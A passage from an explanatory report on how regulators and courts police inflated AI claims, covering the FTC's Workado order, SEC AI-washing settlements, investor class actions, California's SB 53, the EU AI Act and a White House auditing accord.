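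The FTC official who announced the case said the product "did no better than a coin toss", without mentioning that this applied to general-purpose text, so the regulator also widened its claim slightly. The final order, which Frankfurt Kurnit dates to 28 August 2025, doesn't set a permitted accuracy figure. Workado must have "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC for four years. The email is important because most corrections never reach the people who saw the original claim.

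The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, brought its first AI washing cases in March 2024 against two small investment advisers. Delphia said it used its clients' data in an AI system that predicted which companies would do well, but the SEC found that Delphia had built no such system. Global Predictions called itself "the first regulated AI financial advisor", and *Inflated AI claims are under fire* (Weiner, 2026) reports that regulators alleged the firm couldn't substantiate claims like this. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

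| Company | Claim | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | Under 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 | Texas alleged that this was "likely inaccurate" | Explain the metric or hire an auditor; no payment |
| Workado | 98% accurate | 53% in independent tests on general text | Evidence for future claims, email to customers, reports |
| Delphia | AI that learns from clients' data | The SEC found no such system | $225,000 penalty |
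| Global Predictions | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | No substantiation | $175,000 penalty |

### Investors' suits in 2026

Weiner, who heads a large law firm's securities litigation practice in North America, cites a count of 51 AI-related investor class actions in five years, most of which allege that a company overstated its AI. A lawsuit doesn't prove that the company did so, and lawyers often file after any sharp fall in a share price. Innodata, a data engineering company, faced a class action after it lost 30% of its market value in 2024. A short seller, who profits when a share price falls, had accused it of exaggerating the role of AI in its business.

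Weiner says the disputes are shifting from whether a company's AI exists to whether it makes a real difference to profits. The second question is much harder to settle, because a company can have a working model and still mislead investors about what it earns from it. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's head of enforcement has also said staff are looking for companies that fail to disclose their AI use properly. That would make it risky for companies to stay silent about their AI use, as well as to exaggerate it.

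### California's SB 53

General advertising law applies to AI companies. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, specifically covers frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

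Frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, stating its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The larger companies must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report, so companies must now publish some of what they used to publish voluntarily.

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The larger developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example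 through a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

This could cover a false assurance that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon. It doesn't cover an inflated benchmark headline, a staged video or a claim about hallucinations in legal research. It may also miss some strong models, because the threshold is based on computing power and developers keep finding ways to train strong models with less.

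In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose cybersecurity risk OpenAI had rated as high. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour in such a model, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, which it believed this one could not, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

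Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and no public case over the allegation appears to have followed. The dispute exposes a weakness in the law's design. Companies write the frameworks they must follow, so a vaguely worded commitment is harder to break. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

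### The EU's duties and the White House accord

The European Union can impose much larger fines on developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under its AI Act, these developers must give businesses that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

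The information about limitations goes to business customers and doesn't have to appear in a launch post. The Commission can fine a company for giving it misleading information, but misleading advertisements fall mostly under the EU's older consumer law. SB 53 has weaker penalties but more directly regulates what a company tells the public, at least about catastrophic risk.

Under the White House accord signed in September 2026, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that year. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Internal controls are a company's own procedures, such as rules on who must approve a release. An auditor could find no fault with these without comparing a launch post with the tests behind it. The reported plan doesn't mention public statements, though the standards might still cover them.

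### Slow cases and vaguer claims

Tesla dropped "Autopilot" in California nearly five years after the advertising that the DMV objected to. AI models change far more quickly, so if a case about a chatbot took as long, the company would have replaced the model many times before the ruling, and the order would mostly affect how it advertised later models. Workado's case took only four months from complaint to final order, but Workado agreed to settle.

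Settlements are quick partly because nobody has to decide difficult questions, such as what evidence a company needs to support a claim. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), written for the law firm's clients, says that the standards for "competent and reliable evidence" are still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. A company that wants to advertise an accuracy figure can learn from the Workado order that it needs evidence, but not how many tests are enough or how closely they must resemble customers' use.

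None of the four companies that settled with regulators builds frontier models, but the large laboratories could avoid such cases without being more careful. Their system cards contain many qualifications that a lawyer could cite, their boldest claims tend to be vague, and a user who paid $20 for a month's subscription has little reason to sue. Apple's $250 million settlement over Siri concerned a feature that was either on the phone or not, whereas a court would find it much harder to decide whether a model is "aligned".

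The law can also encourage vagueness. Pieces and Workado got into trouble over exact figures, and either could have called its product "highly accurate" at much lower risk, though hospitals would then have learned even less about Pieces's product. Workado can comply with its order by never publishing an accuracy figure again. SB 53 partly avoids this problem because it requires large developers to publish their assessments as well as forbidding misleading ones. A large developer therefore can't escape liability just by saying nothing, although it can still publish no more than the law requires.
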